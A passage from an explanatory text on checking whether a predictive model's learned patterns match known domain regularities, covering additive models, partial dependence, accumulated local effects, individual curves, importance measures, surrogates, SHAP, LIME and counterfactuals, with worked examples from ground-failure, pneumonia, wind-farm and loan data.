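# Checking a model's reasoning against known domain regularities with global and local interpretability methods

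## What is being checked, and what counts as a known regularity?

A predictive model is a fixed rule that turns measurements of a case into an estimate of something not yet measured. A bank's model might take an applicant's income and debts and return the chance of default. Each input variable is a feature, and the output for one case is a prediction. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small invented table of patients. The features are lung capacity, the carbon monoxide in the patient's breath and how well gas passes through the lungs. The label, meaning the answer the model should reproduce, is the result of a Covid-19 test. One patient has values of 3.2 litres, 5.1 parts per million and 82%, and a positive test. Some unknown process in the world connects the features to the label.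 Training searches for a function that imitates this process on past cases, and the search usually favours functions that give right answers, regardless of how they reach them.

Developers mostly judge a trained model by its accuracy, the share of correct predictions on cases they kept out of training. Accuracy is a much weaker guide to why a model is right than to how often it is right.

In the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, for example, the shaking made the ground in some places slide sideways towards the rivers, which engineers call lateral spreading. Researchers later compiled records of 7,291 sites, some of which had spread and some of which had not. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) describes an earlier model that engineers trained on these records with XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small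 decision trees. The model classified about 84% of sites correctly, but in some parts of its input range the predicted risk went down as the shaking got stronger.

A model like this can give correct answers based on a pattern that no specialist would accept. The flaw did not show up in the accuracy figure because very few sites had the conditions where the pattern was wrong. Kumar counts only 4 training sites that were more than 2.5 km from a free face (an open edge such as a riverbank) and had weak shaking. In a data set of 7,291, getting all four wrong would lower accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that even a model with 100% accuracy on a data set may have learned to ignore features that are relevant to the label, because other associations in the data lead to the same answers.

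### Reading a model

To check a model's reasoning, someone has to find the pattern it has learned. A global interpretation describes how the model behaves over a whole population of inputs, while a local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as the one for a particular applicant or site. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) treats both as finding a simple model that closely imitates the complicated one, either everywhere or near a single input. Neither can replace the other, because a global summary can average away a fault that affects only rare inputs, and a local explanation doesn't show how common a fault is.

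People can read some models directly, such as small decision trees, so there is no need to build a second model that imitates them. A tree's explanation for a prediction is the list of conditions that the case met on its way down the tree. *ReSS* (2026) contains such a path for diabetes, in which the patient has high blood glucose two hours into a test, extreme obesity, a raised score for family history, and high blood pressure. The tree predicts "non-diabetic". Every condition on the path is an established risk factor, so a reader can see that something is wrong without a special tool. The prediction came from the labels of the few training cases that happened to follow the same path.

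An additive model is readable in another way, because its score is a sum of separate functions of single features or pairs of features. Anyone can plot a feature's function as a curve, called the shape function, and see how that feature affects the score. A widely used version is the Explainable Boosting Machine, which its developers call a "glassbox" model in InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*. On the Christchurch sites, it was slightly less accurate than less readable models. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) reports 80% accuracy for the additive model, against 82% for a random forest (another sum of many trees) and 84% for XGBoost.

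Analysts explain other models after training. They leave the model unchanged, feed it altered inputs and summarise how the output responds, often as attributions, which are numbers that assign part of a prediction to each feature. SHAP and LIME, the best-known methods, are popular because they work on almost any model. But the explanation they produce is separate from the model, so it can differ from what the model computes.

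### The log-odds score

Additive classifiers do their sums on the log-odds scale. If p is the predicted probability, the log-odds score is s = log(p/(1−p)), with the natural logarithm, and p = 1/(1+e^(−s)) converts the score back to a probability. They add scores because a score can be any real number, while a sum of probabilities can exceed 100%, as 90% plus 20% does.

| Log-odds score | Probability |
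|---|---|
| −4.6 | 1% |
| −2.2 | 10% |
| −1.1 | 25% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 75% |
| 2.2 | 90% |
| 4.6 | 99% |

Hsiao and colleagues work through a made-up example with two features. From a starting value of 0, one feature contributes −0.36, the other contributes 0.13, and their interaction adds 0.25. They print the total as −0.02, which would mean a probability of 49.5% and a "no", but the three numbers add up to +0.02, which means 50.5% and a "yes". The error is harmless in a made-up example, but it shows why readability is useful, since a reader can catch the mistake by hand.

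The effect of a contribution in percentage points depends on the starting probability. A log-odds term of −0.7 roughly halves the odds, which lowers a probability of 50% to 33% and a probability of 10% to about 5%.

### Structure and subject matter

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) distinguishes between being able to follow a model and being able to judge it. In the paper's definitions, interpretability concerns structure, and means that someone can follow, or at least approximate, how the model gets from inputs to outputs. Explainability concerns content, and means that someone can match what they found there to what the field already knows. The paper's example is Newton's law of gravity, which is just as easy to follow with the constant G set to 1 as with its measured value. The two versions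 are therefore equally interpretable, but it takes knowledge of physics to see that one of them is wrong.

On this account explainability depends on interpretability, since nobody can compare a pattern with domain knowledge before finding the pattern. The converse often fails. One can inspect the filters inside an image network at length and have no idea what physical quantity they stand for. (The vocabulary is not universal. Many physicists use the two words interchangeably, and a local explanation in the usual sense involves no domain knowledge at all.)

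### Kinds of regularity

The model's reasoning is compared with domain regularities, which are relationships that specialists expect to hold. They range from a direction, which specifies only the sign of a relationship, to an exact law, which specifies the whole formula. The ground-failure examples below are from Kumar, and the others are from Gambhir and colleagues.

| Kind | Example | What a violation would look like |
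|---|---|---|
| Direction | Stronger shaking never lowers the risk of lateral spreading | Predicted risk falls somewhere as shaking rises |
| Threshold or shape | Groundwater deeper than 5 m rules out spreading | A "yes" at 5.01 m |
| Size of effect | Gravity has the strength that the measured G gives it | The right formula with G = 1 |
| Interaction | A distance over 2.5 km from a free face and shaking below 0.35 g together rule out spreading | A "yes" for a site with both |
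| Irrelevance | The mass of a particle jet should not affect its classification | The verdict shifts when only the mass changes |
| Exact law | The potential energy of two masses is −GMm/r | An extra term, such as α/r³ |

The jet in the table is a spray of particles from a collision, and physicists train classifiers to identify its origin. When they want a classifier to ignore the jet's mass, they can test it by training a second model to recover the mass from the classifier's internal values. Gambhir and colleagues warn that a network can contain information without using it, so recovering the mass doesn't prove that the classifier uses it. The regularity here is that mass should be irrelevant to the classification. An image classifier breaks the same kind of regularity when it recognises horses by a photographer's copyright tag.

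Most regularities hold only under certain conditions, which specialists do not always state. Kumar's 5 m threshold is a cautious reading of earlier work, in which surface damage became negligible once groundwater lay deeper than 3 to 4 m. He calibrated his thresholds to Christchurch and advises engineers elsewhere to set their own. Other regularities assume that all else is equal. For example, shallow groundwater should make spreading more likely, because more of the soil is saturated, but the additive model of Hsiao and colleagues gives a negative score to groundwater shallower than 0.7 m. They found only 21 such sites in the training data, of which 2 had spread. Their best guess is that soil type, which the data set does not record, kept the others in place. If so, the specialists' rule holds when comparing sites with the same soil type, and the model's negative score accurately reflects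 21 sites where the soil was different.

A violation should therefore be investigated before it is called an error. Gambhir and colleagues imagine a physicist who accepts Newton's theory and whose software fits gravitational data with the extra term from the last row of the table. The physicist could blame the software's measure of simplicity, lose some trust in the model, or conclude that Newton's theory is incomplete. General relativity does add a term of that form for an orbiting body.

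Agreement calls for the same caution. A model that relies on the features specialists expected is consistent with their expectations, but those expectations might be wrong. Kumar likewise calls his specifications necessary conditions, so a model can satisfy them and still be wrong in other respects.

### Faithful, true, safe

Arguments about a model's reasoning tend to conflate three questions: whether the explanation is faithful to the model, whether the model's pattern is true of the data, and whether the pattern is safe to act on. The groundwater curve shows how much the answers can differ.

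Faithfulness concerns only the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines it as whether an attribution reports what the model does, as opposed to what a human would do with the same input. The groundwater curve is faithful by construction because it is part of the model. Explanations made after training have to be tested for faithfulness, and the tests do not all measure the same thing. One common test removes the features that the explanation ranks highest and records how far the prediction drops; another keeps only those features and again records the drop. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) observes that when such tests rank explanations differently, the choice of test partly decides which explanation counts as more faithful. Language models' explanations can be more plainly unfaithful. *Why Large Language Models Fail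 at Tabular Prediction* (2026) shows cases in which a model's predictions largely match the correct labels but did not come from the rule it states for them, because that rule describes a quite different boundary.

Counting is the first check on whether the pattern is true of the data. The rate is about 10% at shallow sites (2 of 21), against 42% at all sites, so the dip in the curve reflects something in the records. It is much less certain that the dip would reappear in another earthquake, because there are so few sites.

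Whether a pattern is safe to use depends on the decision it informs. A planner who followed the curve would prefer to build where groundwater is shallowest, which is close to the worst choice available. In a well-known medical example, hospital records showed a low death rate among pneumonia patients with asthma. The pattern was real, but it would be dangerous to use it to decide whom to send home.

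*Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) makes a distinction close to the first two questions. It separates descriptive accuracy (how well an interpretation captures what the model learned) from predictive accuracy (how well the model captures relationships in the data). Its third criterion, relevancy, is whether an interpretation gives a particular audience insight into its problem, but an interpretation can do that without being safe to act on. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), bank supervision guidance issued with two other US regulators, comes closer to addressing that safety question. It separates a model's conceptual soundness from the comparison of its outputs with real outcomes, and adds that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if people misapply it. The guidance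 is non-binding and excludes generative and agentic AI.

### The order of a full check

Gambhir and colleagues argue that analysts should decide how they will respond to a surprising result before they see one, much as experimenters blind their analyses. Otherwise they can easily explain away an unexpected pattern or take an expected one as proof, so a full check starts with a written plan.

1. Write down the regularities with their conditions, and what will happen if the model violates one.
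2. Read the model globally, and note where its behaviour departs from the list.
3. Test the patterns one by one, including in corners of the input range with few cases.
4. Repeat the tests with new samples, random seeds, models and explanation methods, since a pattern that appears once may be an accident of the sample.
5. Explain the disputed case. By now it is clear whether the pattern behind a contested prediction runs through the whole model or only through its neighbourhood.
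6. Search for similar cases with known outcomes, and for outliers among them. Twenty-one sites with shallow groundwater can tell an engineer something that the curve cannot, namely that there were only twenty-one.

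## How can a model's overall behaviour be read?

The easiest models to read as a whole are additive ones, because a set of graphs contains everything they do. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, use the form

g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

E[y] is the expected value of the label, which for a yes-or-no label is the probability of "yes". For a classifier, g converts that probability to the log-odds score. β0 is a constant, each fj is the shape function of one feature, and each fij is a function of two features, which people usually draw as a heat map.

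Their main example is a model that predicts the risk of death for patients with pneumonia. It consists of 56 graphs, one for each of its 46 features and 10 pairs of features. To check that "a high fever raises the risk", a doctor can look at the temperature curve and see whether risk ever falls as the fever gets higher. Features that also appear in a pair take more work to check, because their effect is spread over more than one graph. For example, the heat map for age and cancer adds the most risk for the youngest cancer patients and less for older ones, so the age curve alone doesn't show how risk changes with age among people with cancer.

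### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

Boosting builds a model out of many small corrections, each of which targets the errors that remain after the earlier ones. In ordinary boosting a tree can split on any features it likes, which tangles their effects together. An Explainable Boosting Machine allows each tree only one feature. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) and Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe the training, which goes roughly like this:

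1. Divide the range of each feature into bins, and start every shape function at zero.
2. Compute the residuals, which are the differences between the labels and the current predictions.
3. Grow a shallow tree that predicts the residuals from the first feature alone. Shrink its output by a small factor, the learning rate, and add it to that feature's curve.
4. Recompute the residuals and do the same for the second feature, then the third, and so on. After the last feature, go back to the first.
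5. When the single-feature curves are finished, find the pairs of features that best explain the remaining residuals, and fit functions for those pairs.

A tree with one feature is a list of values, one per bin, so the program can add those values to the feature's curve and discard the tree. For the best results, Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 rounds with a learning rate of 0.01. Such small steps help when two features carry the same information, because training alternates between them and divides their shared effect roughly equally. With large steps, the whole effect would be assigned to whichever feature was trained first.

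The curves also need a common zero. Adding 1 to every value of one curve and subtracting 1 from every value of another would leave all predictions unchanged, so the sign of a score means nothing until a convention fixes the zero. The convention is to subtract each curve's average over the training cases and add it to β0. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) gives a version of the algorithm that does this after every tree. After this centring, a positive score means that a feature value raises the risk relative to the average patient. An analyst can also delete a curve without shifting the average score.

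### Reading a curve

In the pneumonia model, the score for age is flat at −0.27 up to age 50. It crosses zero at about 70, reaches +0.35 at 86 and then levels off. For a patient who is otherwise at the baseline risk of about 10%, the predicted risk is about 8% below age 50 and about 14% at age 86.

The overall rise is what doctors would expect, but the curve also has small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop after 100. Caruana and colleagues judge these features using error bars and a histogram of the number of patients at each age. The error bars show one standard deviation of the scores in each direction across 100 versions of the model trained on resampled patients. The bars are fairly narrow around 67, so that jump may be real, and the researchers suggest that retirement or a change in health insurance might explain it. They are less sure about the jump at 86, where the bars are wider. The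 drop after 100 would violate a rule that risk never falls with age, but there are very few patients over 95, and the bars there are wide enough to allow a flat line.

Error bars of this kind only measure how much a curve changes under resampling, so they can't be used to detect a misleading pattern that runs through all the data. The same model gives asthma a negative score because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and many more of them survived as a result. That pattern would appear in almost any resample.

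A histogram of the data can matter more than the error bars when reading a curve. The heart-rate curve is flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, but the data contain no patients with a recorded rate in that range, so the flat section is not evidence that heart rate makes no difference there. The hospitals had treated such rates as normal and entered them as 0, as they did for 91% of patients.

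A model can have too many terms for anyone to study one by one. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model of hospital readmission, which had 4,456 terms. They suggested sorting the terms by importance and found that usually fewer than a hundred matter for any one patient.

### Accuracy against boosted trees

It is unclear how much accuracy models generally lose by being this readable, but on the pneumonia data they lost none. Caruana and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived. The additive model with pairs scored 0.858, boosted trees 0.849 and a random forest 0.846. In 2019 Nori and colleagues found that the Explainable Boosting Machine did at least as well as XGBoost on four of five data sets. But they ran every method with its default settings, and LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, scored 0.685 on credit-card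 fraud while logistic regression scored 0.979. That gap probably reflects bad settings, so the comparison is weak.

Recent results are less favourable to the additive model. On the Christchurch sites it was four percentage points less accurate than XGBoost. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) trained several models to imitate a wind farm's controller. LightGBM accounted for 72% of the variation in the controller's actions, compared with 61% for the Explainable Boosting Machine. One likely reason is that boosted trees can represent interactions among three or more features, while the additive model is limited to pairs. Neither Nori and colleagues nor Bruninx and colleagues tested tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on many different tables, so their results don't show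 how the additive model compares with these.

### Partial dependence and impossible inputs

For a model with no readable form, the most popular global summary is partial dependence, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. To find the partial dependence on age at 40, the analyst changes everyone's age to 40, leaves their other features alone, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for other ages gives a curve:

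PD(x) = (1/n) Σi f(x, ri)

where f is the model, n is the number of cases and ri stands for all the other features of case i.

Overwriting one feature's values works well if the features are independent of one another. If they are correlated, it can create cases that could never exist, such as a toddler who weighs 80 kg. Similarly, if two features are both either 0 or 1 and are always equal in the data, changing only one of them creates a combination that never occurs there.

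| First feature | Second feature | Occurs in the data? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes, half of cases | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes, half of cases | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Never | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | Never | −5 |

At 0, the partial dependence on the first feature is the average of f(0,0) and f(0,1), which is (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. At 1, it is the average of f(1,0) and f(1,1), which is (−5 + 1)/2 = −2. The curve therefore falls by 4.5. If specialists expect the first feature to raise the prediction, this looks like a serious violation, even though the prediction rises from 0 to 1 between the real cases, (0,0) and (1,1). The whole fall comes from (0,1) and (1,0), which never occur, so training did not constrain the model's predictions for them.

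The strange values would matter only if such inputs began to occur, for example because someone found a way to change one feature without the other.

Partial dependence can mislead when features are strongly correlated. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) simulated 200 cases with two nearly equal features and the label x1 + x2², then fitted a decision tree to them. The partial dependence on x1 was much too high at small values of x1, because the tree overestimated the label where x1 is small and x2 is large, a region with no data.

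One possible fix is to average the predictions only over real cases whose feature value is close to x. In the example of the two binary features, this gives the correct values, 0 and 1. But the method also credits a feature with the effects of everything correlated with it. If a model used only the second feature, the curve for the first would still rise from 0 to 1.

### Accumulated local effects

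Apley's solution, which he later published in a journal with Jingyu Zhu, is to average small changes in the prediction. The analyst cuts the feature's range into intervals. For each case in an interval, the analyst moves the feature to the upper end and then to the lower end, keeps the case's other features, and takes the difference between the two predictions. Averaging these differences within each interval and adding up the averages from left to right gives the accumulated local effects, or ALE:

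ALE(x) = Σk (1/nk) Σi [f(zk, ri) − f(zk−1, ri)] − constant

The first sum runs over the intervals up to the one that contains x, and the second over the nk cases in interval k, whose ends are zk−1 and zk. The constant makes the curve's average zero. Each case moves only within its own interval, so it stays close to its real values. Its other features are the same in both predictions, so their separate effects cancel in the subtraction.

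All this depends on narrow intervals. To see why, suppose the two features in the example are still always equal, but are now spread evenly from 0 to 1. The model returns their average whenever they differ by less than 0.5. Otherwise, it returns 5 if the second is larger and −5 if the first is larger. The four combinations in the table have the same predictions as before.

With ten intervals of width 0.1, no case moves far enough for the features to differ by more than 0.1. Each interval adds 0.05, so the ALE curve rises by 0.5 in total, which is correct for a feature that makes up half of an average. With a single interval from 0 to 1, every case moves to both extremes, many land in the impossible regions, and the curve falls by about 4.6. Partial dependence falls by the same amount because the two calculations are identical when there is only one interval. The original binary features allow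 no interval narrower than 0 to 1, so ALE also falls by 4.5 there and does not solve the problem.

*TWICE* (2026), a study of wages, plots accumulated local effects (ALE) curves alongside partial dependence curves because features such as firm size and productivity are strongly correlated. It states that ALE does not extrapolate beyond the data, but this is approximately true only when ALE's intervals are narrow.

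Very narrow intervals each contain few cases, so their averages are noisy. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) show in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* that this noise depends on the number of cases per interval, while the noise in partial dependence depends on the total number of cases. They also compared partial dependence and ALE on simulated data where two features had a correlation of 0.9, measuring each curve's error against the curve the same method gives for the true function. For a well-tuned XGBoost model trained on 1,250 cases, the mean squared error for the first feature was 0.28 for partial dependence and 0.016 for ALE. Most of the partial dependence error was bias, meaning that it went in the same direction in repeated simulations.

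Heiß and colleagues also compared drawing such curves from training data and from held-out data. Held-out data are preferable in theory, but in their simulations using training data caused negligible bias, and the number of cases mattered more. For an overfitted XGBoost model, the variance of the ALE curve was 0.10 with the 1,250 training cases and 0.53 with 250 validation cases. The simulations covered only two types of model, with few features.

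ALE is also faster than partial dependence. Apley used 1994 census records of 30,162 people to predict who earned over $50,000. An ALE curve took about 9 seconds to compute, and a partial dependence curve took about 9 minutes. The two methods gave nearly identical results on these data, so correlated features don't always make them disagree.

Narrow intervals don't help when the unexpected behaviour starts right next to the data. One example is the model −4.5x1 + 5.5x2, again with two features that are always equal. On real cases the prediction rises from 0 to 1, but the ALE curve for x1 falls by 4.5 however narrow the intervals are. This time the curve describes the model accurately, since the prediction would fall if x1 rose alone. The data can't show whether that behaviour is wrong, because x1 never rises alone.

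This last model is additive, so its shape function for x1 has the same steep fall. Correlated features can therefore affect additive models too, even though their curves don't have to be estimated. An Explainable Boosting Machine learns in small steps that alternate between features, which makes such a lopsided split unlikely, but Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a correlated feature and retraining would change the other curves.

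### Opposite effects in subgroups

Averages can also hide how a model behaves for particular groups. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, simulated 1,000 cases in which the label falls by 5 for each unit increase in x2 when x3 is negative and rises by 5 when x3 is positive. When they trained boosted trees on these data, the partial dependence on x2 was nearly flat, as if the feature hardly mattered, because the opposite effects in the two halves of the population cancelled out.

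Their remedy is to leave out the averaging and draw one line per case, called an individual conditional expectation curve:

ICEi(x) = f(x, ri)

The average of all these lines is the partial dependence curve. In the simulation, the lines form an X, with about half rising and half falling. Differences in shape can be hard to see when the lines start at different heights, so Goldstein and colleagues also shift them to a common starting point. If the shifted lines are identical, the feature doesn't interact with any other. If they fan out, there is an interaction, and colouring the lines by a second feature can show whether that feature is involved.

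In one random forest model of house prices in Boston neighbourhoods, the age of the houses made little difference to the predicted price on average. But the predicted price tended to rise with age in neighbourhoods where houses had more rooms than the median, and to fall with age in the others. A specialist who expected older houses to be cheaper would have found the average curve unremarkable and missed the neighbourhoods where the model predicted the opposite.

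Individual curves still use impossible inputs. In the binary example, the line for a (0,0) case goes from 0 to −5 and the line for a (1,1) case goes from 5 to 1. Both fall, so the individual curves don't expose the fault. Goldstein and colleagues mark each case's real value with a dot on its line, and the parts of the line far from the dot are less trustworthy. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends partial dependence and individual curves only for independent features, and ALE for correlated ones. But ALE is also an average, and it would be flat in the simulation with x2 and x3. An analyst who suspects both correlation and subgroups needs ALE plots and individual curves.

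### Importance and interactions

Some regularities concern whether a feature should matter at all, such as the mass of a particle jet. The usual check is permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001. The analyst measures the model's error, shuffles one feature's values among the cases, and measures the error again:

importance of feature j = error after shuffling feature j − original error

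A feature that the model ignores scores exactly zero. The score has no sign, so readers can't tell from it whether a model uses a feature in the wrong direction.

Shuffling also creates impossible inputs. In the binary example, let the correct labels be 0 and 1, so that the model's error is zero. Shuffling the first feature gives half the cases a mismatched pair, and the mean squared error rises to 10.25. A model that always predicted 0.5 would have an error of 0.25.

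A more careful version, conditional permutation, shuffles a feature only among cases with similar values of the features correlated with it. In the example this changes nothing, so each feature gets an importance of zero even though together they determine every prediction. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, work out the general problem for a linear model whose features have a variance of 1. A feature with coefficient β and a correlation of ρ with another feature has a conditional importance of β²(1 − ρ²). With β = 1 and ρ = 0.95 that is about 0.10, which ranks below the 0.16 of an independent feature with a coefficient of only 0.4. Rankings built from averaged Shapley values, the attributions that SHAP computes, involve the same choice between impossible inputs and distorted importance.

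Zhu and Apley propose a measure that avoids both faults. Like ALE, it follows small changes along paths through the data, and it then takes the variance of the resulting curves. In their own tests, its feature rankings were similar to those of the older methods when the model extrapolated well, and more reliable when it extrapolated poorly. It also took far less computation.

Importance measures can also detect interactions. A feature's main effect is its effect averaged over all the other features, and its total effect includes every interaction it takes part in. A large gap between the two indicates strong interactions. In the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, the variance of x2's main effect is zero, while that of its total effect is about 8.3 (25/3).

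To find out whether pairs of features are enough to describe a model, Zhu and Apley suggest adding up all its single-feature and pair effects and calculating how much of the variance in the predictions this sum reproduces:

R² = 1 − Var(f − sum of effects) / Var(f)

A value near 1 means that graphs of single features and pairs describe nearly everything the model does. A much lower value means that the model also relies on interactions among three or more features, so a regularity that holds in every graph might still fail for some such combination.

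Graphs of pair effects are easy to misread because they leave out the main effects. In Apley's census example, the pair effect for a 75-year-old falls by 0.5 on the log-odds scale as weekly working hours go from 35 to 80, but adding the main effect of working hours turns this fall into a rise of about 0.6. A reader who saw only the pair effect could wrongly conclude that the model predicts lower earnings for older people when they work more.

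### Surrogate models

The remaining option is to train a readable model, called a surrogate, to imitate the original model, using the original's predictions as training labels, and then read the surrogate. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate matches the original. For numerical predictions, the usual measure of fidelity is again R², the share of the variation in the original's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

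Bruninx and colleagues measured both fidelity and usefulness. They trained a neural network to adjust the output of a Belgian offshore wind farm in a simulation based on real data, and then trained readable models to copy the network. The farm can save money by adjusting its output when the grid has too much or too little power. The costs below are averages over the last six months of 2023.

| Controller | Fidelity to the network (R²) | Cost, € per MW per quarter of an hour |
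|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 3.22 |
| Decision tree, depth 2 | 0.38 | 1.21 |
| Decision tree, depth 3 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| The same, with terms chosen by experts | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Original neural network | – | 0.21 |

The Explainable Boosting Machine did well as a replacement for the network, removing 89% of the cost compared with the network's 93%. It is much weaker as an explanation of the network because it fails to reproduce 39% of the variation in the network's actions, and a violation of a domain regularity could easily go unnoticed in that part.

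Conversely, a surrogate can break a rule that the original model may respect. When the farm had produced more than scheduled so far in a quarter-hour, the Explainable Boosting Machine raised the target output further, and when the farm had produced less, it lowered the target. This makes sense while the farm is deliberately holding back power, since it continues the same strategy. At other times the surplus or shortfall is only a forecasting error, and adding to it doesn't help the grid. Bruninx and colleagues rewrote the term so that it applies only while the farm is holding back. The curve alone can't show whether the neural network had the same fault or the simpler model introduced it. That would require testing the network itself on pairs of situations that differ only in how much the farm has produced so far.

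## How can a single prediction be explained?

Suppose a bank's model predicts a 60% risk of default for a loan applicant with low income and high debt. The predicted risk would be 30% if only the income were normal, 20% if only the debt were normal, and 10% if both were.

| | Normal debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Normal income | 10% | 30% |
| Low income | 20% | 60% |

All the main local methods can work from these four numbers. Their results often differ, mostly because they measure different things about the applicant.

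### Reading off an additive model

The terms of an additive model explain its prediction. Suppose the model's curves are zero at a normal income and a normal debt. On the log-odds scale, the constant is −2.20, low income adds 0.81, high debt adds 1.35, and the interaction between them adds 0.44. The total is about 0.4, or a probability of 60%.

Without the pair function, the prediction would be 49%. Low income and high debt together raise the risk by 20 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects, but nearly half of that excess comes from converting log-odds to probabilities. Whether two features seem to interact therefore depends partly on the scale.

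An Explainable Boosting Machine centres its curves, so its terms compare the applicant with the average applicant rather than with one whose income and debt are normal. The explanation is exact with either comparison.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Other models have no such list of terms, so an analyst has to divide the 50 points between income and debt in some other way. Changing one feature at a time from its normal value to the applicant's doesn't give a single answer, because each feature's share depends on which is changed first.

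| Order | Low income adds | High debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 10 points | 40 points |
| Debt first | 30 points | 20 points |
| Average | 20 points | 30 points |

The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to 50 points, the whole difference between 10% and 60%. Lloyd Shapley proposed the calculation in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee built SHAP on it in 2017. For d features the formula is

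φj = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out feature j. Here v(S) is the prediction when the analyst knows only the features in S, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before j. With two features, both fractions are 1/2.

Twenty features can form over a million groups, so programs usually approximate Shapley values. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared the SHAP program's results with exact calculations on classifiers small enough to allow them, and the two almost never ranked the features in the same order.

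On an additive model without pair functions, SHAP returns the centred curves. If the model has pair functions, SHAP divides each one between its two features. The applicant's pair function value is 0.44 on the log-odds scale, and half of it is added to each feature, for totals of 1.03 for income and 1.57 for debt.

### The reference population

The calculation needs a value for each feature that the analyst treats as unknown. The example uses a normal income or a normal debt, so the reference is a single imaginary applicant. If the analyst instead compares the applicant with people who have high debt and a normal income, the starting point becomes 30%. Income then gets all 30 remaining points, and debt gets none because everyone in the comparison has high debt.

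Changing the reference group can also reverse the sign of a SHAP value. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference group's average. Suppose the predicted risk rises by one point for each percentage point of income spent on debt payments, and the applicant spends 30%. The SHAP value is +10 points relative to all applicants, if they spend 20% on average, but −15 points relative to refused applicants, if they spend 45% on average.

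SHAP usually averages over many reference cases, and there are two common ways to do it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, write them as

interventional: v(S) = E[f(xS, R)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(xS, R) | XS = xS]

Here xS stands for the applicant's known values and R for the unknown features. The interventional version draws R from the whole reference population, and the conditional version draws it only from people who share the applicant's known values. The most widely used SHAP software uses the interventional version, which is much easier to estimate.

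The model −4.5x1 + 5.5x2 shows how much the choice can matter. As before, the two features are always equal in the data. Here both are 0 in half the cases and 1 in the other half, so the average prediction is 0.5. When both are 1, the prediction is 1.

| Version | Attribution to x1 | Attribution to x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −2.25 | +2.75 | 0.5 |
| Conditional | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.5 |

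The interventional values reflect the coefficients, but computing them requires evaluating the model on impossible inputs. The conditional values avoid those inputs. Once x1 is known to be 1, x2 must also be 1, so the two features share the credit equally. The conditional values would be exactly the same for a model that used only x2. Someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature therefore needs the interventional values, while the conditional values suit questions about what can be inferred about the prediction from a feature.

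### LIME

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It makes many altered copies of the case, gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original, and fits a linear formula to the model's predictions for them. For the loan applicant, LIME chooses b0, b1 and b2 to minimise

Σ π(z) [f(z) − (b0 + b1z1 + b2z2)]²

where z1 is 1 if a copy keeps the low income and 0 if it has a normal one, z2 does the same for debt, and π(z) is the weight of the copy. (A further penalty keeps the formula short when there are many features.) Suppose the unchanged applicant has a weight of 1, a copy with one change has a weight of w, and a copy with two changes has a weight of w².

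| w | Low income | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 points | 30.0 points |
| 0.5 | 23.3 points | 33.3 points |
| 0.1 | 28.2 points | 38.2 points |

With equal weights, the coefficients match the Shapley values in this example. As w shrinks, they approach 30 and 40, the effects of correcting only income or only debt. These effects add up to more than 50 points because each includes the whole interaction.

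No single value of w is correct, so an analyst should report the value used and how well the formula fits. At w = 0.5, the formula gives the applicant a risk of 57.8%, close to the model's 60%, but it gives someone with normal income and debt a risk of 1.1%, compared with the model's 10%. SHAP's general-purpose version also fits a weighted linear formula, but its weights force the formula to match the model exactly at both points and make the coefficients equal to the Shapley values.

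### Counterfactuals and sufficient reasons

A refused applicant may be more interested in the decision than in the score. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change that alters the outcome:

minimise ‖v‖ subject to decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x)

where v is the change and ‖v‖ is its size. Someone has to decide how to measure size, for instance how many euros of extra income count as much as one euro less of debt.

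A sufficient reason, by contrast, is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Both explanations depend on where the bank sets its limit.

| The bank refuses above | Counterfactual | Sufficient reason |
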